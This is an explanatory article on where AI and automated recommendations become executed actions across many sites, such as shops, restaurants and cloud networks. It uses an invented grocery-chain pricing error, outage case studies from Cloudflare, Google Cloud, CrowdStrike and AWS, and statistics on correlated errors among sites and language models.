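# Automated decisions carried out at hundreds of sites at once, and where AI recommendation ends and execution begins

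## Central systems that advise and act for many sites

Chains of shops, restaurants and clinics repeatedly make the same decisions, such as what to charge for a bottle of detergent, whether a burger is on today's menu, and how cold a building should be at three in the afternoon. People in each building used to make many of these decisions, or at least carry them out. Companies increasingly compute them in one place and send the result to every building they run. Some of the software uses machine learning or a language model, but much of it is a database with fixed rules, and a chain can automate a great deal without AI.

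A site is one location or unit that receives decisions from the central system, such as a store, clinic, data centre or vehicle. The central system is the software that computes these decisions and sends them to all the sites (engineers call the sending part the control plane). Its output may be a recommendation, which changes nothing until someone who could refuse it acts on it. Execution is the step that changes something in the world, such as displaying a new price on a shelf, sending an order to a supplier or restarting a machine. The execution boundary is the point after which an output takes effect unless somebody intervenes.

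The same output can be a recommendation or an executed decision. If the software proposes $4.99 for a jar of coffee and a manager can still reject it, the price is a recommendation. If the tills start charging that price a minute later, the company has let the software set it, whatever the feature is called.

### One price, followed through five steps

The running example is a grocery chain with 600 stores and one central pricing model. The chain and its figures are invented.

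A decision in this chain starts with data on supplier costs, past sales, stock counts and rivals' prices. In one supplier's file, the cost of a single pack of a product is wrongly labeled as the cost of a case of ten. The pack should sell for $20. Unit errors like this are common, and this one occurs before any AI is involved.

The model then divides the cost by ten, applies its usual margin and arrives at a price of $2, with no errors in its arithmetic.

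The price then reaches an approval gate, a point where an action waits until a person or a rule allows it. A pricing manager could review the day's changes here, but the invented chain has turned on auto-accept, a setting that carries out recommendations without a new human decision. Companies usually set limits on auto-accept, but this chain has not limited how far a price may fall. So the price crosses the execution boundary at this step, before it reaches any store.

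Distribution follows. The central system sends $2 to the tills and the electronic shelf labels in all 600 stores.

The last step is the effect at the site. Each store sells five of the product an hour and takes in $18 too little on each one, so it loses $90 an hour. Across 600 stores the chain loses $54,000 an hour. (The example holds sales at five an hour to keep the sums simple. A real shop selling a $20 product for $2 would probably empty the shelf.)

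A fault like this, which makes many sites go wrong together, is called a common-cause error. Six hundred clerks typing prices by hand would also make mistakes, perhaps more in total, but they would get different products wrong on different days, and some would charge too much. The blast radius is the share of sites, customers or money that one wrong change can reach. It is one store in 600 for a clerk's typing slip and the whole chain for the bad supplier file.

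### Why firms centralise

The practice is much older than the current wave of AI. According to Walmart's *Pricing*, the retailer installed its first computer network in 1969 and was early to connect its stores, distribution centres and home office. Price matching stayed manual for longer, and for decades it relied on the weekly insert in a local newspaper or on a customer who mentioned a lower price down the road. Walmart now uses publicly available online information, so it can lower its own prices faster.

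The most obvious reasons to have a central system act for many sites are speed and labour. Walmart's *How the Shelf Got Smarter and Our Jobs Got Easier* (2026) reports that a single store stocks more than 120,000 items and has thousands of price updates a week. With paper tags, several employees took days to make a batch of changes. With digital shelf labels, small screens that show whatever price the central system sends, the same work takes minutes. Walmart says staff can spend the saved time with customers and on keeping shelves full, but another company could just as easily cut its payroll.

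The other attraction is consistency. When paper tags are out of date, the shelf shows one price and the till charges another. Using a single source for both removes that mismatch, and in this sense Walmart can fairly claim that the labels "help ensure errors do not occur". The claim does not cover a price that is wrong at the source, because the shelf and till would then show the same wrong figure and a customer comparing them would see no discrepancy.

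Central systems also do work that nobody would do otherwise. BrainBox AI, which supplies software that runs heating and cooling equipment, reports that it saved the discount chain Dollar Tree $1,028,159 in electricity over one year at about 600 stores, or roughly $1,700 a store. No retailer would pay a person to tune the air conditioning in each store for that sum, but the saving can be worthwhile when one piece of software does the work at 600 stores, and later at thousands.

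When employees changed price tags by hand, anyone putting a $2 paper tag in front of a $20 product could stop and ask about it. Employees at the chain's other stores had the same chance, and only one of them needed to call. This accidental check is easy to overlook because it was never in anyone's job description. When the last steps need no person, the company loses it, along with the delay that gave employees time to catch the error. The only checks left are those that somebody designed. However, central distribution also means that once someone spots the error, the correction can spread as fast as the error did.

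The people who stay also do different work. Checkers & Rally's, an American burger chain, uses voice AI to take orders at its drive-thrus. The system handles 1.1 million orders a month, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026), and the number in which the crew had to step in fell by half between January and early December. The crew now deals with the exceptions. This saves labour, and it also means that a person sees fewer orders before the kitchen starts cooking.

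### Shelf labels: a person still presses the button

Walmart had digital shelf labels in about 2,300 of its American stores in March 2026 and expected to have them in every store within a year. The company runs more than 4,600 stores in the United States, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Walmart to Expand Digital Shelf Labels Chainwide* (2026), so the plan would roughly double the number of stores with the labels.

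The labels only display prices and involve no AI. Walmart says they "change how we show price, not how we determine price", and it rules out both surge pricing, which raises prices at busy times, and prices that depend on who is shopping. Software clearly helps Walmart follow its rivals' prices, but the company does not say which shelf prices a model proposes and which a person works out, so the AI's share in any one price is unknown.

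The next step is better documented. Walmart calls its price updates "people led" and says employees review and push approved changes through a secure system, typically outside shopping hours. By this account, the system distributes prices automatically once an employee releases them. But "approved changes" is ambiguous. Store employees may be able to reject a price that looks wrong, which would make each price a recommendation until they release it. Or head office may have already approved the price, so that employees only choose when it goes live. That would be a much weaker check, though a person would still look at the list before the store opens.

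### Menus: three accounts of one feature

Burger King's assistant, Patty, speaks to restaurant staff through their headsets. In *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets that will track the friendliness of drive-through*, Durbin (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the chain was testing Patty in 500 American restaurants and planned to offer BK Assistant, the wider platform behind it, to all its American restaurants later that year.

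Most of what Patty does is give advice, which takes effect only if a person acts on it. It recites recipes, explains how to clean a machine, tells the manager that the Diet Coke is running low and passes on a customer's complaint about a messy bathroom. It also registers whether employees say "please" and "thank you" and shares this with managers, which Burger King describes as coaching.

Removing a sold-out item from the menu is different, because customers can no longer order it. Here the published accounts disagree about who acts:

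- Staff give the order. In Durbin's report, employees who have run out of an ingredient can tell Patty to take the item off the digital menus. A person decides and the software carries it out.
- Patty gives the prompt. The Canadian Press' *Burger King to bring AI-based voice coach to Canada later this year* (2026) has the tool prompting staff to remove unavailable products, which would make its output a recommendation.
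- No one need be involved. According to The Jerusalem Post, the system can update digital menus automatically when ingredients run out or equipment breaks down.

Burger King's statements suggest that Patty acts automatically when an item runs out, but they do not confirm it. The company told Restaurant Dive that Patty unites tills, kitchen equipment, inventory and digital ordering in "one command center". In remarks to The Verge reported in PC Gamer's *Say hello (and thank you) to Patty, Burger King's new AI chatbot*, chief digital officer Thibault Roux said that managers receive an alert when an item runs out and that "within 15 minutes, the entire ecosystem will remove it from stock". He did not say whether the manager has to confirm the removal, or what happens if the manager ignores the alert. *RBI Reaffirms Growth Algorithm, including 8%+ Organic Adjusted Operating Income Growth* (2026),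 an investor announcement from parent company Restaurant Brands International, mentions only "inventory management".

All three accounts could be true of different situations, with staff reporting some shortages and the stock system detecting others. It is also unclear how much of the removal is AI. Roux described Patty as the voice of a larger platform that also tracks inventory and equipment. Taking an item off a screen when the count reaches zero needs only an ordinary rule, and the OpenAI model may only turn an employee's spoken request into a command. If each removal concerns one restaurant's own shortage, a mistake loses that restaurant some sales of one item. A fault in the shared stock software would be more serious because it could affect many restaurants at once.

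### Cooling: the software acts every few minutes

Dollar Tree's heating and cooling is the clearest case of execution without a person. BrainBox AI, now part of the equipment maker Trane Technologies, started with 616 stores and has since extended its control to nearly 3,000, according to Trane Technologies' *How Sajid Combines AI and Ambition to Transform Energy Efficiency at Scale*. BrainBox AI reports that 400 of the early stores were running autonomously within two months. Its AI models take in weather forecasts and data from each building's control system, then send commands to the rooftop units. A brochure from Trane (2023) advertises that the service makes its improvements "without the need for human intervention".

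BrainBox AI describes the general design as a loop that runs every five minutes, day and night. The system extracts data on the air side of a building, runs it through the AI and passes the resulting commands to a separate safety service, which intervenes if it detects trouble in a fan, a damper or another part. When an alarm sounds, the AI's control ends and the building returns to its default settings. Technicians on site can also overrule the AI. The equipment uses BACnet, a common language for building controls that ranks commands from 1, the highest priority, to 16. The AI typically writes at rank 9, just below a manual override, so a setting made by hand takes precedence.

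A five-minute loop runs 288 times a day. If all 3,000 Dollar Tree stores use it, that makes 864,000 rounds of commands a day, too many for staff to approve individually, so human oversight has to come afterwards. A team at BrainBox AI monitors uptime and performance across the stores and checks whether the AI's decisions are producing the promised savings. This suits the task fairly well, because running a shop two degrees too warm for an hour does little harm.

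People still make the decisions that cost real money, one at a time. When a unit seems faulty, the software supplies evidence and Dollar Tree's own staff decide whether to send a technician, which its energy manager, Charles Stark, described to BrainBox AI as "a $750 to $1,500 decision". Under the same contract, the AI changes the temperature by itself.

The same supplier also draws this line between products. Trane Technologies lists AI Control, which runs equipment by issuing live commands on its own, alongside ARIA, a virtual building assistant that uses a large language model and takes "human-in-the-loop" actions, meaning that a person stays involved in them. The company markets ARIA as an agent, the usual term for an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, even though AI Control is the one that acts without a person, so a product's label is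 a poor guide to where recommendation ends and execution begins.

Other suppliers are moving toward AI Control. In June 2026 Axiom Cloud, until then a refrigeration specialist, launched a module that finds inefficiencies across fleets of rooftop units and fixes them through the buildings' existing controllers. Climate Control News' *Axiom goes beyond refrigeration* (2026) reports that it does so without manual intervention.

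## How one decision reaches every site

The wrong $2 price in the invented grocery chain reached 600 stores because they all took their prices from the same source. Real failures of this kind also start with something that many sites share. It is often more ordinary than a pricing model, such as a list of costs, a settings file, a database or an outside service provider.

### What the sites share

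A shared model is the most obvious route. Cloudflare, a company whose network stands between websites and their visitors, uses one to estimate whether each request for a web page comes from a person or a bot (an automated program). According to its documentation page *Bot scores*, Cloudflare trains this model on traffic from its whole network and retrains it periodically. If one round of training went wrong, the scores could shift for every customer who relies on them. The same product has an optional detector that learns what is normal for a single customer's website, and a mistake there would mostly affect that customer.

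Shared input data can do as much damage while the model works perfectly, as the supplier's mislabeled file did in the grocery chain.

A settings file holds values that the software at each site reads while it runs, such as a temperature range or a list of patterns to look for. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty one to Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company had defined 21 input fields, but the code that used the file supplied only 20 values. Windows crashed on more than 8 million machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. This was automation without AI, since CrowdStrike keeps such files separate from its AI detection.

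A replicated database keeps copies of the same records in many places. Companies use one so that each region can read its records locally and keep working if another region fails. If a record is wrong, the database copies the error to those places too.

A failure at a shared supplier can take down the services of companies that have changed nothing themselves. On the evening of 12 June 2025, Ventrata, a firm that runs online checkouts for other businesses, warned that some orders and payments might not be going through. Its own systems were up, but it depended on Google Cloud, which was failing. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, lists Cloudflare, Spotify, OpenAI, Anthropic and Replit among the other services that went down.

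Buying from several suppliers helps only if they have nothing important in common. Gergely recounts in *The Pulse* that the monitoring company Datadog ran on three cloud providers in 2023 and still had an outage that cost it $5 million. Its machines had all installed the same operating system update at about the same time.

Sites can also fail because they receive nothing from the central system. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, some of the company's network gateways could not fetch the settings they needed from the control plane on 30 September 2026, and customers had intermittent trouble managing several networking services for almost six hours.

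### Software travels slowly and settings travel fast

Large companies usually release new software in stages. Cloudflare tries a new version on its employees' traffic first, then on a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. If the measurements look wrong at any stage, the system can automatically restore the old version. But *Code Orange* (2025), the plan Cloudflare published after two outages, explains that changes to settings in 2025 skipped these stages and reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds.

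Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a comparable service with more than 200 locations, also handled software and settings differently. According to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, new software takes two to three weeks to reach every location, while a customer's change of settings used to pass through its stages and health checks in five to ten minutes. On 29 October 2025 a bad settings change passed every check and reached every location before it caused a crash, because the crash happened in a clean-up task that ran after the servers had reported success.

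A company can choose to slow down the data it sends. Microsoft, for example, sends out its shared lists of attack signatures every day but holds them for more than 12 hours along the way.

CrowdStrike's AI models were part of its main software, which went to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The file that crashed Windows skipped these stages, and customers could not delay it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts its release at 04:09 UTC and its withdrawal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. At Cloudflare, by contrast, the data for an AI model took the fast route. Whether a change involves AI is therefore a poor guide to how carefully a company will release it.

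The fast route is useful because attackers change their methods within hours, and a customer who blocks an address wants it blocked now. But it also relies on the mistaken assumption that data is safer than code because it contains no new instructions. A new value can send old code down a path it has never taken before. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, ranks changes to data as the most frightening, followed by changes to settings and then changes to code.

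### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

The model in Cloudflare's bot detector makes its estimate from traits of a request, called features, which are listed in a feature file. In November 2025, a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network, which has data centres in hundreds of cities. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), written by the company's chief executive, describes in detail what went wrong. All its times are in UTC.

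At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions on the database to get finer control over who could run which queries. The change worked as they intended, but it also let users see a second set of tables underneath the usual ones. The query used to build the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. Until that morning it had returned each column once, but now it also returned the same columns from the underlying tables, and the duplicates went into the file as extra features.

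The next link was a limit. Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, set aside memory in advance for at most 200 features. The detector used about 60, so the limit looked generous. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the newer version of the proxy detected the problem but had no instructions for dealing with it, and it crashed. Visitors saw an error page. (Prince describes the file as having doubled in size. Sixty features doubled would be only 120, and he does not explain how the count got past 200.)

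The first errors appeared at 11:20 according to Prince's text and at 11:28 according to his timetable. An automated test detected them at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later.

The network then began to alternate between working and failing. Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. The query produced a bad file if it ran on a part that already had the new permissions, and a good file if it ran on any other part. Either way, the file went to the whole network. If a quarter of the cluster had changed and the query was equally likely to run on any part, the entire network would have had a 25% chance of getting a bad file every five minutes. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the monitoring company's own measurements, describes how the same test of the same service could succeed at 11:35,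 fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Once every part of the cluster had the new permissions, every file was bad and the failure became steady.

Cloudflare staged the original change across the database, but the database's output went everywhere at once. The gradual release therefore did not protect the network, and it made the fault harder to recognise.

Engineers at first suspected an attack that floods a network with traffic, because the fault kept clearing and returning, which internal errors don't usually do. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down at about this time. This was a coincidence, but some of the team took it as a sign that an attacker was targeting both. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues that unstable symptoms like these are generally much harder to diagnose than steady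 ones, even for experienced engineers.

Engineers spent much of their early effort on Workers KV, a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the proxy. At 13:05 they reduced the damage by routing Workers KV and Access, which handles logins, around the problem. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the system from making and sending new files, and by 14:30 they had put a good file in place across the network. Most traffic then flowed normally, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare later said the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with these times.

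AI played a limited part in this failure. The model made no wrong prediction, and a price list with too many rows could have crashed a till in the same way. The model contributed by requiring a new file every few minutes, because a bot detector with old data soon falls behind the bots.

### When a missing score counts as a bot

Some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash when it received the bad file. It failed to calculate bot scores and gave all traffic a score of zero.

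Cloudflare's bot score normally runs from 1, for a request that is almost certainly automated, to 99, for one that almost certainly comes from a person. According to Cloudflare's documentation, a score of 0 means that the detector did not evaluate the request. A rule that matches scores below 30 will still match those requests.

Customers write their own rules about what to do with a score. The samples in Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* show how much depends on the wording:

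- "Block if the score is below 30" also catches a zero, so it would have turned away real people.
- "Block if the score is exactly 1" lets a zero through.
- "Show a test if the score is above 1 and below 30" lets a zero through too.

The last two rules together cover the same scores as the first, 1 to 29, so on an ordinary day a customer might see little reason to prefer either version. Prince writes that customers with rules to block bots would have seen many false positives, meaning real visitors treated as bots. Customers who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing.

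Cloudflare supplies a bot score, and the customer decides what to do about it by writing a rule in advance, perhaps months before a visitor arrives. When the visitor arrives, a score that meets the rule triggers the block immediately, and nobody has a chance to refuse. So although the score looks like a recommendation, execution begins when Cloudflare produces it. The same is true of a forecast in a shop that lets software reorder stock whenever the forecast passes a set number.

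This kind of failure may also be harder to spot than a crash that shows an error page, because a sudden rise in blocked bots could look like a detector working correctly during an attack.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Five months before Cloudflare's failure, Google had a failure that started with a much smaller piece of data. Google Cloud rents computing power and storage to other companies. When customers' software sends requests to Google Cloud, a program named Service Control checks that the sender has permission and has not used up a quota. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own database, but Google replicates the records in those databases around the world almost instantly, because quotas apply across all regions.

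On 29 May, two weeks before the outage, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and began releasing the code region by region, according to its incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints in full. The code had a serious fault, but the faulty code ran only when it met a certain kind of policy record, and no such record arrived during the release. Each region looked healthy, so Google released the code to the next.

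At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time (17:45 UTC) on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields went into the databases. Copies reached all of Google's regions within seconds. In each one, Service Control read the record, ran the new code, looked for a value that did not exist and crashed. When it restarted, it read the same record and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new code included what Google calls a "red-button", a switch that could turn off that part of the program. The switch was ready to go out about 25 minutes after the problem started and was in place everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions began to recover first, but us-central1, one of the largest, took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

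The following table compares the two outages, using Google's report and Prince's timetable. Cloudflare's times run from 11:28.

| Time from the start | Cloudflare | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers investigating | 4 minutes | within 2 minutes |
| Cause identified | 2 hours 9 minutes | within 10 minutes |
| Remedy in place everywhere | 3 hours 2 minutes | within 40 minutes |
| Last part restored | 5 hours 38 minutes | up to 2 hours 40 minutes for Service Control |

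Google's last figure leaves out the products that depend on Service Control, some of which took longer to recover. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of the public status updates, shows the incident open for seven hours and 27 minutes. Google probably found its cause sooner than Cloudflare did because the same program kept crashing, while Cloudflare's fault came and went.

Google's customers had less information. The company took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down the system that publishes them. GitLab's *Incident Review* logs Google's acknowledgement at 18:49 UTC. Ventrata had told its customers four minutes earlier that Google was the source of the trouble.

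From outside, the failure looked less uniform than a crash in every region would suggest. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) found that some requests timed out and others returned various errors. Requests to Spotify repeatedly returned the code for "not authorised". ThousandEyes takes this as a sign that some copies of Service Control kept running and read the blank fields as meaning that the user had no permissions. Google's report mentions only crashes, so this remains an inference. If it is right, a missing value led to a refusal, as a missing bot score did at Cloudflare.

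This was automation without AI. According to ThousandEyes, Google told customers that the cause was an invalid automated update. Google's report describes a database record, a quota check and a programming error, but mentions no AI model. It doesn't explain who or what wrote the blank fields. Hochstein wonders whether a customer might have submitted the change.

### Everyone restarts at once

By the time Google had switched off the faulty code everywhere, a large number of Service Control tasks in us-central1 were restarting at once. Each one needed to read from the same regional database, and together they overloaded it. Google calls this a "herd effect", and it can keep a system down long after someone has fixed the original fault.

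Suppose 10,000 tasks restart at once, and the database they all query can answer 500 requests a second. Most of the tasks get no answer in time. If they all retry exactly one second later, the database receives nearly as many requests as before, and it may waste much of its capacity on requests that have already timed out.

The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff. After each failure, a task waits for a random time before trying again, and the longest possible wait doubles with every failure, from 1 second up to 32. Once the 10,000 tasks are spread over 32 seconds, only about 310 arrive each second, and the database can keep up. The waits need to be random because tasks that all waited exactly 32 seconds would collide again.

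Service Control did not have this remedy, so engineers had to limit how fast new tasks could start and send some reads to other databases.

Amazon's cloud business had a worse failure in October 2025, and its account again mentions no AI. Two automated programs interfered with each other and deleted the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) puts the start at 11:48 p.m. and the repair of the addresses at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes later. During the outage, many of Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with the program that manages them, and they had to register again before they could take on new work. So many needed to register that registrations expired before they were complete and went back into the queue, which AWS describes as "congestive collapse". AWS had no established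 procedure for this, and engineers tried several fixes before they reduced the incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines at 4:14. The servers had all registered by 5:28, three hours and three minutes after the addresses were repaired, so this one consequence took longer to clear up than the original fault had lasted.

Cloudflare had a milder version of this problem. Ten minutes after the good feature file was in place, a backlog of customers trying to log in, many of them repeatedly, began to overwhelm the control panel, which stayed unreliable until about 15:30.

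A chain of shops can expect the same thing on a smaller scale. If 600 stores lose their connection and regain it in the same second, they may all request the full price list at once.

### Why no site said no

Cloudflare and Google both trusted their own internal data. Cloudflare's proxy code assumed the feature file was valid because Cloudflare had made it. The limit of 200 features did catch the bad file, but nobody had decided what should happen when a file exceeded the limit. One of the company's first promises afterwards was to check its own files as strictly as it checks what users send. In May 2026 Cloudflare traced both its November outage and another in December to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. Google's code, similarly, did not allow for a blank field in one of Google's own records.

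Both companies also sent the data everywhere before anyone could see what it did in one place. Google concluded that it should spread such records gradually, even when there are business reasons for speed. Cloudflare decided that near-instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary", and now releases most of its internal settings in stages. Hochstein raises a fair doubt about this, because regions that receive data at different times will hold different data for a while, which could itself cause failures. How much that matters depends on the data. A customer's quota should be the same everywhere, but two supermarkets can charge different prices for coffee for an hour without much harm.

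Finally, no site could reject the instruction it received. A Cloudflare server that received the bad file had often been running on a good one five minutes earlier, and could have kept using it if programmers had written the software to do so. In the grocery chain, a till that charged $20 for an item yesterday has enough information to flag a price of $2 today.

Cloudflare's customers had little choice either. ThousandEyes saw some of them start routing visitors around Cloudflare at about 11:48, when Cloudflare first acknowledged the problem. The social network X did so at around 13:40 and became reachable again, but the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Bypassing Cloudflare also meant losing its protection against bots. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that many other customers could not bypass Cloudflare at all. To change their settings, they had to log in to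 Cloudflare's control panel, and the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that the same fault had broken.

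## How losses grow with the number of sites and the time to detection

If nobody stops the $2 price for four hours, it costs one store in the invented grocery chain $360. It costs the whole chain $216,000. Both figures come from the same formula:

loss = sites reached × loss per site per hour × hours until stopped + what cannot be undone

The last term covers one-off damage that remains after someone has corrected the mistake, such as thawed food or customers who never come back. It is zero in this example.

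Because the first three terms multiply, an alarm that catches the error an hour sooner saves a single shop $90 and the chain $54,000. A chain can therefore afford monitoring that no shop owner would pay for. This is an advantage of running everything from one place, but only if the chain buys the monitoring.

Losses don't always build up steadily. A freezer set too warm may cause almost no loss for three hours and then ruin everything inside it, so the loss depends on whether somebody notices before the food thaws.

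### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose each of the 600 store managers sets the price of a product every morning and gets it wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, six stores have the wrong price each day. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies, is about 2.4, so on most days between two and eleven stores have the wrong price.

If one system sets the price for every store, with the same 1% error rate, the average is still six stores with a wrong price per day. But on 99 days out of 100 there are none, and on the other day there are 600. The standard deviation is about 60.

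This also affects what the chain can learn from experience. With 600 managers, somebody makes a mistake almost every day. The central system has a 74% chance of making no mistakes in its first 30 days, and head office could easily take an error-free month as proof that the system works.

Most real chains fall between these two cases, because their managers attend the same training and read the same supplier files. For n stores that each err with probability p, the formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

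variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

r is the correlation between the errors of two stores. It is 0 if knowing that one store made a mistake doesn't help predict whether the other did, and 1 if the stores are always right or wrong together. The part before the bracket is the variance for independent stores. The bracket accounts for the correlation between each store's errors and those of the other n − 1.

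Even a small r has a large effect. At r = 0.1, one store's mistake raises the chance that any other given store is wrong from 1% to about 11%. The bracket comes to 60.9 and the standard deviation to about 19. Dividing 600 by 60.9 gives roughly ten, so the 600 stores spread risk no better than ten independent stores would. Opening more stores barely helps, because at this correlation the figure cannot exceed ten.

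The average correlation doesn't determine how bad the worst day can be. Suppose two chains each have 600 stores, a 1% error rate and an average correlation of about 0.1. In the first chain, a shared fault hits every store about one day in 1,000, and otherwise the stores make mistakes independently. In the second, ten regional systems each set prices for 60 stores and fail independently. Both chains average six wrong stores a day, with a standard deviation of about 19. But in the first, all 600 stores are wrong at once roughly once in three years, while in the second, one region fails about every ten days and all ten practically never fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for groups of three or more AI models, the correlations between pairs cannot determine how often the whole group fails together.

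Insurers worry more about many losses at once than about the average loss. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning agent, but not a thousand simultaneous losses from a failure further upstream.

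### When centralising still pays

A central system may make far fewer mistakes than 600 busy managers, because the chain can give it better data and have specialists check it, and it doesn't get tired. But it must be accurate enough the rest of the time to make up for the rare day when its decisions are wrong at every store.

We model the total loss when k stores act on a wrong decision as k + ck², where one unit is the loss from a single such store on its own. The ck² term is the extra harm from the stores being wrong together, and c sets how severe that harm is.

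For the independent managers, k averages 6 and k² averages 41.94 (the variance, 5.94, plus the square of the average, 36), so their expected daily loss is 6 + 41.94c. If the central system errs on only 0.2% of days, k is 600 on those days and zero on the rest, so its expected daily loss is 1.2 + 720c. The two losses are equal when c is about 0.007, and above that the central system has the higher expected loss.

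At that point a chain-wide mistake costs about 5.2 times as much as 600 separate ones. For the four-hour price error, that would be $1.1 million instead of $216,000. The break-even moves with the accuracy of the central system:

| Central error rate | Centralising loses once c exceeds | Cost of a chain-wide mistake at that point, relative to 600 separate ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1 time |
| 0.5% | 0.0017 | 2 times |
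| 0.2% | 0.0071 | 5.2 times |
| 0.1% | 0.017 | 11 times |

As a rough rule, if a system makes mistakes one-fifth as often as the managers, its chain-wide mistakes can cost up to five times as much per store before its total losses exceed theirs.

A chain rarely knows which row of the table applies to it. A system with a 0.2% daily error rate has a 48% chance of making no mistakes in its first year. A year without mistakes is good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but it does little to distinguish a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%.

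### What makes the extra harm large

A store that orders too little milk can borrow spare stock from the next store or from the warehouse. If all 600 stores order too little on the same day, they have nobody to borrow from, and the dairy may have already sold its milk elsewhere.

Support staff can also be overwhelmed. Suppose the chain's help desk can handle 100 calls an hour and each store with the error makes two. Ten stores make only 20 calls, but 600 make 1,200 in the first hour, leaving 1,100 waiting at the end of it, or eleven hours' work. Stores then wait longer for a fix, so a larger number of affected sites also makes the errors last longer.

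This happened to the robotaxi company Waymo in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets already jammed, which made the congestion worse. The same procedure had worked in smaller outages. AI was driving the cars, but the trouble began with the power cut and grew because they all relied on the same queue for help. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate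 case.

A chain-wide mistake can also be harder to recognise. A simple comparison between stores picks out one that sells ten times as much of a product as its neighbours, but if sales rise tenfold at every store, none stands out, and the chain has to compare today's sales with last week's. But a drop in the whole chain's income is hard to miss, so the chain may discover a large mistake sooner than a small one.

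Some harms grow more slowly than the number of sites. For example, correcting one central price for all 600 stores takes head office less work than finding and correcting six separate mistakes. Each chain has to estimate c from its own operations.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A chain could try to lower the correlation by buying models from several vendors, for example by using one in the north and another in the south, or by having a second model check the first one's prices. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. The best evidence is about language models, but many chains use more specialised software for prices and stock, so the numbers below are a guide and can't be copied directly into the formula.

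In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against 12.7% by chance. Sharing a developer added only two to seven percentage points, so most of the overlap also exists between competitors' models. More accurate models shared more of their errors. However, this measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and two very good models might have few of those.

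Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and 17 of the problems (5.2%) were missed by every model. That was about 2.5 times the number predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, although 17 cases is a small sample. No multiple-choice science question in his test was missed by every model, but 10 out of 79 were when he removed the answer options. Setting a price or an order quantity is closer to answering without options, because nobody supplies a short list that contains the right answer.

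Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. His formula for the number of independent votes divides the nine judges by the same bracket as in the variance formula above, and the result is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the nine agreed unanimously, they were right only 91% of the time. ("Right" here means agreeing with the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous.)

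Kohli's figure for human panels was between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, better than the models' but still well short of full independence. The break-even calculation therefore favoured the 600 managers too much. If their errors correlated at 0.1, centralising would do worse only when c exceeded about 0.015, twice the earlier figure.

Estimating quantities is closer to what a stock system does. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme items were given less weight. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human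 forecasters. Part of the 0.77 comes from his method, because a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. The human range also comes from a different study.

Having several models vote does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were right were sometimes outvoted.

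### A second model as a checker

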